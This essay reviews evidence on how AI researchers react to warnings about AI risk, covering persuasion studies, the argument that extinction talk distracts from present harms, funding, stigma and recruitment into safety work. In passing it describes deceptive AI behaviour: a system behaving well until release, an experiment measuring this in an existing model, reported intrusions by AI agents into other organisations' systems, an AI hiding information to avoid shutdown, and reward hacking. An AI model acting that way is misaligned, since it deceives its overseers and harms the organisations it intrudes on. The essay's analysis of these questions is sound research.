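After reading, participants were slightly more concerned about catastrophic risk on average, but the change was not statistically significant. Field also found no significant difference between the readings. Participants reacted similarly to Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario and the news article, and the scenario did not persuade them or visibly make them more resistant to the idea.

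Participants also rated how plausible and convincing they found the arguments and evidence. Russell's excerpt received the highest ratings, but its readers did not change their beliefs detectably more than readers of the other texts. This supports the objection to the 2022 pilot, because researchers in this study found one text more convincing, yet their beliefs stayed about the same.

*Of Myths and Moonshine* ranked in the middle of the eight readings in Gates and Burns's study and first among the four in Field's. It is not a technical text in the sense of premise 4, since it offers no experiments or measurements and compares the problem to the story of King Midas. It compared better with Joy's and Aschenbrenner's warnings than with Steinhardt's posts. A text's ranking depends heavily on which other texts are in the test, as it did when the Seismic Foundation tested 18 messages on the public.

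Field's experiment was too small to rule out an effect of ordinary size. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 for each reading if they were spread evenly. With two groups of 22, a study will usually detect a difference only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger. The average fear appeal in the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues had an effect of 0.29. Asking people the same questions before and after the reading makes the test more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect an effect that small.

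The loss of 24 participants may also have biased the results. If some researchers closed the survey because Aschenbrenner's scenario irritated them, the results leave out the very people premise 3 is about. They could equally have run out of time. Field's 10% response rate creates a similar problem, because researchers who strongly dislike the subject may have ignored the email, while those who cared about safety may have been keener to reply.

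Newer randomised tests would help, but few exist. The ten self-described experts who heard Soares speak at Harvard were too few to make up for that shortage.

### Unfamiliar concepts and low concern

Many of the experts in Field's study did not know basic AI safety terms. Of all participants, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The term refers to the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods of checking AI systems that are becoming more capable than the people who check them.

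Participants who knew AI safety concepts were more worried about AI risk. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Participants more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of -0.23).

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, rather than from disagreeing with it. If so, campaigners should focus less on tone and more on teaching the concepts. But the correlation is weak, since familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05), and it doesn't show whether the familiarity or the belief came first. A researcher who is already worried about AI is more likely to read about the subject and learn its terms than one who thinks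 it is nonsense.

The safety researchers in the sample also make the correlation harder to interpret. Most came from a Cambridge fellowship that trains people to work on AI risk, where they would have encountered both the field's vocabulary and its worries. On the five-point scale, they gave the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated an average of 1.57, compared with 3.27 from academics and 3.57 from people in industry. Even a few people who score so differently on both measures can produce a correlation across the whole sample, so the correlation may be much weaker among other researchers.

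In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who said they had thought only a little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as the full sample. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for low concern, this group should have given a lower figure, though thinking about a subject isn't the same as knowing its technical terms.

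Field's experts also held mixed opinions. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The percentages add up to 120, so at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. They may well support safety research but dislike a campaign that says everyone will die. Only 17% of all the experts thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

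### Tone, evidence or conclusion

Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* explains the disagreement better than the contrast between frightening and calm messages does. It distinguishes two ways of thinking about AI risk. In the passage Field quotes, the engineering approach starts from existing or past machine-learning systems and looks for problems that are already serious, or for small ones that seem likely to grow. The philosophy approach considers “the limit of very advanced systems” and accepts thought experiments that would be implausible for present systems.

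The worry that an AI might deceive its supervisors shows how the two approaches differ. A philosopher might imagine a system that has its own aims and knows when people are testing it. Such a system would have a reason to behave well until its release, whatever its aims were, so good test results would not be reassuring. An engineer would first want to see a model do something like this. The o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues is engineering in this sense because it measured what an existing model did.

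Neither the philosophical nor the engineering approach has a fixed tone. Philosophy can be as dry as Carlsmith's talk, and an engineer's report of a real accident can be terrifying. Steinhardt did not reject the philosophical approach. His text, the favourite of the researchers Gates and Burns studied, includes a defence of thought experiments, but he works in their field and began with examples they would recognise.

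The table compares five of the texts. Researchers' reactions do not follow the tone closely.

| Text | Character | Researchers' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's posts | Start from existing systems and say little about extinction | First of eight in 2022 |
| Gates's talk | Reports researchers' views on alignment and existential risk | Joint second of eight in 2022 |
| Russell's excerpt | Short general warning by a textbook author | Middle of eight in 2022, most convincing of four in Field's survey |
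| Carlsmith's talk | Calm philosophical case for existential risk | Last of eight in 2022 |
| Aschenbrenner's excerpt | Vivid scenario of the near future | No detectable difference from a news article in its effect on beliefs |

The comments Field published suggest that evidence matters more than tone, at least to the researchers who commented. One objected to both, complaining of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others criticized the reasoning. One compared a forecast of rapid growth in computing to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions, which in the participant's view treated a chip with enough transistors as equal to a brain. Another said that anybody who could predict the future by extending a line on a graph would be rich from the stock market. Removing the frightening language from the scenario would not answer either of these last two objections.

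Some researchers reject the idea of an AI takeover. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one participant named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans. Another thought that neural networks could never produce AGI. Someone who believes that has no reason to accept a takeover scenario, however it is written, because they think the system it describes will never exist. Others accepted that AI could do enormous damage but expected it to come from unethical companies or the slow erosion of shared facts.

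Experts seem to accept catastrophe more readily than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 international experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and a very bad cyberattack might cause such a loss without any AI escaping human control. The panel also included people who don't build AI, so it is only a rough guide to what practitioners think.

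To separate these objections, an experiment would need to vary tone, evidence, author and conclusion independently. Researchers would read an argument written plainly or dramatically, with or without experimental results, and attributed to either a well-known machine-learning researcher or a campaigner. It would conclude that AI might cause either serious accidents or extinction. Testing all 16 versions would require several hundred practitioners. The outcomes measured should include something that takes time or effort, such as applying for a safety course or spending an afternoon on a research problem. For now, the evidence that dramatic writing puts researchers off consists of a few complaints and comparisons between texts that differ in almost every respect.

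### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

The researchers who answered Gates and Burns in 2022 wanted empirical evidence, and by 2026 they had much more of it, including incident reports of behaviour that a researcher could once have dismissed as a thought experiment. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that agents from Anthropic and Meta had also intruded on other organisations' systems.

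In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including senior executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. They argued that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The statement doesn't describe an AI takeover, and the signatories' request was technical. The number of signatures therefore shows that practitioners will sign a sober warning about losing control, but not how many would have refused to sign a more dramatic one.

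The signatories were also motivated more by the speed of progress than by any particular misbehaviour. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) found the same worry in interviews with 25 AI researchers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' forecasts implied that a deadly AI catastrophe was about five times more likely if progress was rapid than if it was slow. Both the optimists and the pessimists among the forecasters thought that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. Someone who came to expect faster progress could therefore become much more worried without changing their mind about alignment or hearing the danger framed differently.

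Several well-known researchers gave alarming estimates in September, after Coxon's resignation. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) described growing alarm within the industry. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind saw at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. These estimates are poor evidence that researchers had changed their minds, because Nanda already worked on safety and at least 38% of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had given a figure of 10% or more.

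Paul Christiano's statement is better evidence of a change. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The timing was new. But Premise 3 concerns researchers who were not already convinced, and Christiano has worked on alignment for years. One of his talks was among the eight introductions that Gates and Burns tested.

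Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in an autumn survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. In 2023, published researchers surveyed by AI Impacts were divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better. This difference may not reflect a shift in opinion, because the surveys used different questions and samples, and researchers who want a slowdown may be more willing to answer a survey about one.

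Even if researchers have become more worried, it would be hard to attribute the change to the incidents alone, because over the same months models improved quickly, colleagues resigned in public, and company heads called for a slower pace. A researcher may have found the Hugging Face report convincing, or may have found it easier to admit to a worry after a chief executive did.

AI Impacts is in the best position to measure the change, because it has kept nearly all of its questions the same since 2016. Its 2024 wave came too early to capture any effect of these incidents. In a new wave, it could also show half of the respondents a short factual account of the Hugging Face break-in before they estimate the risk of extinction, and show the other half nothing. If the respondents who read the account gave higher estimates, that would be much stronger evidence that researchers respond to what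 AI systems do than any number of statements from worried employees.

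## Whether dramatic warnings distract researchers

Researchers can accept that AI might kill everyone and still think that talking about it harms their field. The most common complaint is the distraction hypothesis, the other half of premise 3. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that reading about extinction makes the public less concerned about immediate harms. But a research field, unlike survey participants, has to divide up limited working hours, grants and jobs.

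Critics who say that dramatic warnings distract AI research may mean that researchers put their effort into speculative problems, that money and institutional attention shift away from immediate harms, or that AI risk gains a fringe reputation that keeps capable people away. The complaints about effort and reputation are hard to combine, because capable people can't be spending much time on a subject they avoid.

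### Effort on speculative problems

The complaint is older than ChatGPT. In 2016, Crawford and Calo argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, an article in *Nature*, that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Their case needs four premises:

1. Hospitals, courts and employers already rely on AI systems, and some of these systems harm people.
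2. Researchers have no agreed methods for assessing how such systems affect people over time.
3. Researchers who could develop these methods are occupied with hypothetical future machines.
4. They would turn to deployed systems if the fears died down.

Crawford and Calo support the first two premises well. In one of their examples, a machine-learning system that predicted complications from pneumonia recommended sending asthma patients home, although they were at high risk. The system was trained on records of patients who needed further care, and asthma patients rarely appeared in those records because the hospital automatically sent them to intensive care. Someone had to study the hospital's rules as well as the algorithm to catch the error.

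The evidence for the third premise is much weaker. Crawford and Calo say that hypothetical situations, above all a superintelligence that rules or destroys humanity, had dominated public debate, but this doesn't show how researchers spent their time. They don't defend the fourth premise. Researchers may have neglected deployed systems for other reasons, such as a lack of training in social science or companies' reluctance to share data, and those reasons would remain even if the warnings about extinction stopped.

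Counting papers is a more direct test. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) found 2,783 papers through two large databases and the references of influential papers. They removed those that did not focus on AI, gave no safety motivation or applied only to a narrow use. They then sorted the remaining 383 AI safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, by the type of risk each addressed.

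Most of the papers dealt with problems in existing systems. The largest of the eight groups covered noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when some of their training labels are wrong. Other groups covered inputs that attackers design to fool a system, and systems whose workings nobody can inspect. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers that directly discussed existential risk, including how to contain a malevolent superintelligence. This distribution suggests that takeover scenarios had not dominated safety research.

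The choice of papers partly explains this result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in many papers by engineers who make classifiers more reliable and may not consider themselves safety researchers. The review mostly left out preprints, and it did not cover online forums such as LessWrong, where people who worry about takeover often publish. It therefore shows that research on making AI safe is broad, but not how people who fear extinction divide their time. The search also ended on 1 November 2023, five months after the extinction statement, which was too soon for many papers inspired by the statement to have passed peer review.

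Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, cover a later period, 2020 to 2025. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They define safety research as work on robustness, alignment and long-term existential risk, and ethics research as work on fairness, accountability and AI's present social effects. Of the 6,442, they classified 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed.

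The two fields are therefore almost the same size in this sample, so safety research has not replaced ethics research. However, the sample includes two conferences devoted to ethics and society and only a small one on secure and trustworthy machine learning. It also leaves out preprints and company reports, which probably makes safety research look smaller than it is. Totals also can't show whether any researchers switched fields. A better test would check how many people who published on bias before 2023 later moved to alignment, compared with similar researchers in earlier years.

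About 94% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller collected were about neither safety nor ethics. If new safety researchers come from all of AI research, nearly all of them would otherwise have worked outside both fields, for example on making models more capable. The third premise depends on safety taking people mainly from ethics, which nobody seems to have shown.

Work on distant problems can also help with present ones. The 2016 agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned philosophers' worries into five research problems, as Roytburg and Miller describe. They connect one of these, avoiding negative side effects, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that pursues paperclips even when this harms everyone. They connect another, scalable oversight, to the challenge of supervising a superintelligence. Both problems also arise in existing systems. For example, a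 company that uses AI to write more code than its engineers can read already has trouble with oversight.

The best-known technique with such origins is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Paul Christiano, who was already working on alignment, was the first author of an influential 2017 paper on it. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, and other chatbot developers use it too. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list a paper on training language models this way among the most cited papers on controlling AI systems.

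This example weakens the complaint about effort, but it is only one success, and other researchers might have developed the technique without any fear of superintelligence. The technique also made chatbots much easier to sell, and a critic who thinks companies are releasing AI too quickly could reasonably see that as a harm.

### A divided field

Even if few researchers have switched from ethics to safety, the two groups might work apart and learn little from each other. To measure the separation, Roytburg and Miller built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their sample, linking co-authors. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. If the authors had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about half.

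That percentage seems to exclude authors who worked on both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were with their own side. All three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation includes only authors who worked on one side. Yet 51% of the authors in the network had worked on both, by the generous standard of matching keywords from both lists.

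Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure was still about 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so the network depends on a few people whatever they study. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors could reach each other through five or fewer collaborations, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

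The two fields are partly separate, but this doesn't show that dramatic warnings distract anyone. The separation makes one kind of distraction less likely, because if researchers rarely move between the fields, few can be leaving bias for alignment. The warnings also may not have caused the split. Ethics researchers often draw on law and social science, while safety researchers mostly come from computer science and philosophy, and the two groups attend different conferences. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the argument about distraction itself helps keep the groups apart, which is plausible but untested.

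The split could still matter outside universities. Roytburg and Miller say that major international reports on AI safety have concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias. UNESCO's recommendations on the ethics of AI cover fairness but not long-term catastrophe. If each group advises governments separately, the one with better access will shape policy, even if no researcher has changed topics.

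### Money and institutional attention

In June 2023, about four weeks after the extinction statement, *Nature* published an editorial called *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its main charge, quoted by Price (2024) in *Big bang, low bar*, was that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The Oxford Internet Institute had published a similar argument that focusing on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to people whom AI is already harming.

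The warnings of September 2026 revived the complaint. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that AI poses many real risks but thought constant talk of the end of the world had made things worse. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued that a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity also sounds worth an enormous investment. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru said executives market their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, to avoid liability under existing laws. Outside the political left, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school made the complaint quoted in the title of Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*.

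Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that company heads issued their warnings just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. But Lennard also mentions that AI stocks had fallen in the days around the warnings. A few days of share prices are weak evidence, but they give little reason to think that talk of extinction reliably raises money.

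Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument so that they could test each part. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has the four effects in the table. The second is that if it does, it distracts from the harm AI is doing today. They asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from immediate harms.

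| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes, funding for generative AI nearly octupled after 2022 | No evidence, and ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money can support both kinds of work |
| Executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly, but academics and others are prominent too | Probably not, since executives already had power and money | It could, but companies in many industries do this |
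| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Unlikely, since companies seem to use other strategies | It could, if they also played down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Mostly not, since recent laws and orders covered deepfakes, bias and fraud | Unlikely, since California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | It could in principle |

The argument is weakest on the middle question. Investment rose while people were talking about extinction, but it would probably have risen anyway after ChatGPT became popular. To support the first premise, critics would need to show that talk of existential risk changed what investors, companies or politicians did. They would also need to support the second premise, which assumes that attention to one kind of risk comes at the expense of the other.

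Swoboda and colleagues fairly conclude that the claims are largely unsupported, but a lack of evidence for distraction doesn't show that it never happens. Their counterexamples come mostly from California and one presidential order. Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though this doesn't affect the logic. One of their replies is particularly weak. They doubt that AI executives gain from exaggerating risks, because executives in industries such as tobacco have usually minimised them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how a company head might gain by warning that AI could be catastrophic, presenting the company as the responsible developer, and concluding that it must build the technology before somebody worse does.

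Most of this debate concerns companies and governments. For researchers, the most relevant question is who funds which work. Transformer, whose main funder is the philanthropy Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the risks of very powerful AI. Training programmes for alignment researchers depend heavily on a few similar donors.

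The $205 million shows that worry about existential risk brings in money, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to research on bias. Coefficient Giving has close ties to effective altruism, which began with causes such as malaria nets and deworming. If its donors had never worried about AI, they might have been more likely to fund global health than fairness research. Public money has apparently not moved to alignment on a large scale either, since Transformer says that US federal funding agencies have little interest in it.

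Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving funding and that public interest in their subjects was steady or growing. This is the best direct evidence against a loss of funding, but it predates the $205 million. Testing the claim now would require yearly grant totals for both fields from before 2023 onwards, including money from governments, foundations and companies. Even then, a fall in ethics funding might have other causes, such as political hostility to work on bias.

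Some critics have changed their minds. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, responded to Hoes and Gilardi's study by publicly calling the distraction argument a mistake. He had also expected campaigns about existential risk to crowd out campaigns about immediate harms. He came to think that the two had helped each other, starting with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though the campaigners were generally unwilling to work together.

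In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, the safety researchers Brauner and Chan (2023) likewise argued that people could discuss both. How much work on one concern helps with the other depends on the project. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could help auditors find racial bias and developers detect deception. But removing biased material from training data may do almost nothing to prevent a takeover, as Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge. In such cases, a funder with one grant would have to choose between the two concerns.

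Price replies differently, arguing that existential risk deserves attention even if it is improbable, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights and suggests this as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI. By that standard, even a researcher who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 should take it very seriously, and *Nature* was reckless to dismiss the subject as "fearmongering".

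This is a good argument for studying existential risk, but it does not show that such study has taken no resources from work on immediate harms. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and argues that people who work on both kinds of risk together will waste less of them.

### A fringe reputation

The last version of the complaint is that takeover stories make alignment look like science fiction or a cult, so capable researchers avoid it because they don't take it seriously or because they worry about their careers. This would leave the field with fewer good researchers and fewer knowledgeable critics. Supporting this argument requires evidence that the stigma exists, that dramatic warnings cause it, and that it changes what people choose to work on.

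Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make a milder version of the argument that dramatic warnings distract researchers. They warn that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may make people who doubt the forecasts resist safety measures in general. They call these potential drawbacks, and their review of 383 papers doesn't test them, because it doesn't cover researchers who stayed away from the field.

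There is good testimony that AI alignment carried a stigma among academics. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed both alignment and the wider community worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard University, compared academics' attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Price reports that in July 2023 the *Washington Post* also quoted critics who thought claims about existential risk sounded more like religion than research.

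The written record from before ChatGPT fits this account. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Krueger co-wrote, says its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. Researchers may have left the subject out to protect their reputations. They may also have thought a technical agenda should describe problems and leave the motivation to others, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* largely did.

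It is less clear that dramatic warnings caused the stigma. Krueger has pointed to the field's habits, including overconfident claims on LessWrong that led some established academics to conclude that its users knew very little and didn't realise it. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual conferences, some said they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and others said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Transformer also reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers from the safety community rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. Toning down public warnings would not fix any of this, but safety researchers could fix some of it by submitting their work to reviewers who don't already agree with them.

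The stigma seems to have faded since 2023, at least among younger researchers. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors in alignment, rose about 20-fold in three years. Its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's, according to Transformer.

This growth came while company heads, newspapers and bestselling authors were warning most loudly about extinction, so the warnings can't have hurt the field's reputation enough to stop it growing. They may even have helped by making the worry respectable, which was the purpose of the extinction statement. But ChatGPT also made AI more important to everyone, and safety research began to offer more money and jobs, so the field might have grown even faster without the warnings.

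Growth among applicants is also weak evidence about the attitudes of the senior academics who hire staff, review papers and award grants. Transformer found that considerable distrust of the field's work remains in some circles, and prominent critics such as Gebru and Marcus still publicly reject the most dramatic claims. Researchers could measure the remaining stigma by sending hiring committees otherwise identical CVs, half describing the research as work on preventing AI takeover and half as work on making AI systems reliable.

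## What brings researchers into AI safety work

Premise 4 is that technical framing recruits practitioners into safety work. Recruitment here means that practitioners change what they work on, not just that they agree with the argument about AI risk or take an interest in the research. More people are applying to train as AI safety researchers, but that does not show what persuaded them to apply.

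Researchers who think AI risk is a serious concern don't always work on safety, and some who do may not share that concern. In Field's survey, more than three-quarters of AI experts said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but most of them worked on something else. An engineer who thinks AI takeover is nonsense might still join a safety team because it is hiring and the problems look interesting.

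### A problem to start on

Technical framing is supposed to recruit people by making it easy to start. Suppose a campaigner tells a doctoral student in reinforcement learning that AI may one day take over. Even if she believes it, she doesn't know what experiment to run, and her supervisor may think the subject is a waste of time. If she instead reads that AI systems often find ways to score points without doing the task, she can study the problem whatever she thinks about extinction. She can build a small game that rewards cheating, train systems on it with two different methods, and compare how often they cheat under each. She can send the results to a conference where she already publishes, and a hiring committee will count the paper like any other.

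*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is the best-known attempt to supply such tasks. Its six authors, including Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and argued that people could discuss these productively without invoking extreme scenarios. They used a cleaning robot to explain five problems.

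| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because nobody has time to check every decision |
| Safe exploration | Try a new mopping technique on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from an office in a factory, where they are dangerous |

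In 2021, when models were much larger, Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues drew up a newer list in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. It covers robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual events), monitoring (noticing when a model malfunctions or has hidden abilities), alignment, and hazards in the systems around a model, such as weak computer security. Two years later, Hendrycks's organisation published the extinction statement.

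Researchers cite both papers widely, but citations don't show that anyone changed topic, and there is little evidence that either paper drew researchers into AI safety. *Concrete Problems* listed scalable oversight as one of five research problems in 2016. Yet years later, more than half of the experts in Field's survey had never heard the term or knew only its name.

The timing doesn't fit well either. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls that practical safety research grew slowly for a few years and then surged from 2020, four years after *Concrete Problems* and a year before *Unsolved Problems*. Krueger attributes the surge to large language models, which had abilities that only specialists could get them to use. Alignment methods made the models do what users asked, which made the subject commercially valuable. Most of the researchers who took it up then did not engage seriously with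 existential risk.

If Krueger is right, many researchers started working on alignment because of a specific problem in systems they knew, so part of premise 4 holds. However, the systems themselves, rather than a research agenda, made the problem hard to ignore. An agenda may have helped by giving newcomers names for what they were seeing, but nobody seems to have asked a representative group of them.

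### After the conversation

Vael Gates's interviews with 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022 come closest to tracking whether people who agree with arguments about AI risk go on to act on them. Gates chose 92 of the researchers from those who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates asked them to imagine an AI chief executive that leaves information out of a memo so that humans won't shut its plans down, and then asked what they thought of the argument. The interviews were calm discussions of an idea central to many takeover scenarios, though they did not use technical framing in the strict sense.

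| Measure | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Said at some point that the alignment argument was valid | 55 of 95 |
| Were potentially interested in alignment research | 13 of 55 |
| Reported a lasting effect on their beliefs five to six months later | 42 of 82 |
| Reported taking a new action at work by then | 12 of 82 |

Among the 50 researchers who answered both questions, those who accepted the alignment argument were about as likely to be interested in working on the problem, or to be working on it already, as those who rejected it (32% and 31%). *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, a companion analysis, likewise warns that willingness to work on alignment is a poor measure of sympathy with the arguments.

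Interest did not predict action either. None of the 13 interested researchers reported doing anything new at work, though only 11 of them replied to the follow-up. All 12 who did report something new had either said they were not interested or given no clear answer. This may be chance, because even if the 11 had been as likely to act as everyone else, there would have been about a 15% chance that none of them would. Still, counting expressions of interest as recruits probably overstates how many researchers the field has gained.

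The figure of 12 is hard to interpret because a "new action" could be anything from reading a paper to dropping a research programme, and the researchers were reporting it to the person who had interviewed them. Gates also tended not to ask about alignment work when a researcher had rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them, so 13 of 55 probably overstates interest in the whole group.

The reasons researchers gave fit the theory behind technical framing better. Nearly all the interested researchers said they needed to learn more, or wanted a more specific research question or some incentive. Some of the others wanted examples of the danger in existing systems. Many said it wasn't their problem, or that they lacked the right skills. Both lists of research problems had appeared by then, so researchers either hadn't come across them or needed something closer to their own work.

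*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students in Europe. They ranged from chats beside a poster to invited talks. When Marius Hobbhahn began with existential risk, people were less likely to take him seriously, and some suspected him of seeking attention. More of them found the subject interesting when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing what happens inside a neural network. He then suggested a route into AI safety from each person's own research. For instance, someone in reinforcement learning could work on how to design rewards.

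Even so, people who agreed that the problem was very important "rarely change their actions". They knew that safety work might be hard to publish and that colleagues might not take it seriously. Hobbhahn stopped trying to convert people and settled for explaining why some researchers worried, then pointing out steps his listeners could take. He knows of people who entered the field because of conversations with him, but he doesn't say how many.

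Hobbhahn's account is the best direct support for technical framing, and it mainly supports the claim that researchers are more receptive to such framing. It is one person's impression, and he did not assign the two openings at random. Over the years, his pitch also improved, he became more senior, and AI systems became more impressive, which may explain some of the better reactions.

### How people in the field say they entered

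*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers, without being given options to choose from.

| Influence | Share who listed it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit | 20% |
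| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing on existential risk | 4% |
| MATS, the research training programme | 2% |
| An online course in AI safety | 2% |

The published list includes influences that only five people named, but neither *Concrete Problems* nor *Unsolved Problems* appears in it. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Ord, who all warn of catastrophe, received 61 mentions in total, so at most 19% of respondents named any of them.

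The survey results point to personal contact more than any text, but they don't separate the effect of the contact from the effect of the message. University groups often introduce students to AI risk through arguments about catastrophe. One future OpenAI employee received Ord's book *The Precipice* when he arrived at Harvard as a first-year student, then joined a group of seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk.

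That is one of eight career stories the grantmaker collected, and catastrophe comes early in most of them. Hobbhahn, who advises others not to open with existential risk, entered the field through a book about it. During his first week at university, someone gave him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which is about machines that outthink humanity. He took a master's degree in machine learning and began a doctorate to prepare for safety work. He later founded Apollo Research, which ran the o3 experiment with OpenAI.

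Other evidence points to *Superintelligence*, which was one of the main books on AI risk when the safety researchers interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher* were becoming interested in the subject. Burden and colleagues (2023) say in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that attention from the book and from the success of deep learning together attracted talent and funding. The two came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell from the field's history how much each contributed.

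*Superintelligence* is closer to Carlsmith's philosophical talk than to the story of Sable, so its readers are better evidence about the effect of warnings of catastrophe than about the effect of dramatic writing. The book rarely turned people into researchers immediately. In the eight stories, they usually became researchers several years later, after a summer programme, an invitation or a new friendship. One man had always thought superintelligence would be frightening but did not expect it in his lifetime. He became a safety researcher after he joined a reading group at university, made most of his close friends there, and got a place at MATS.

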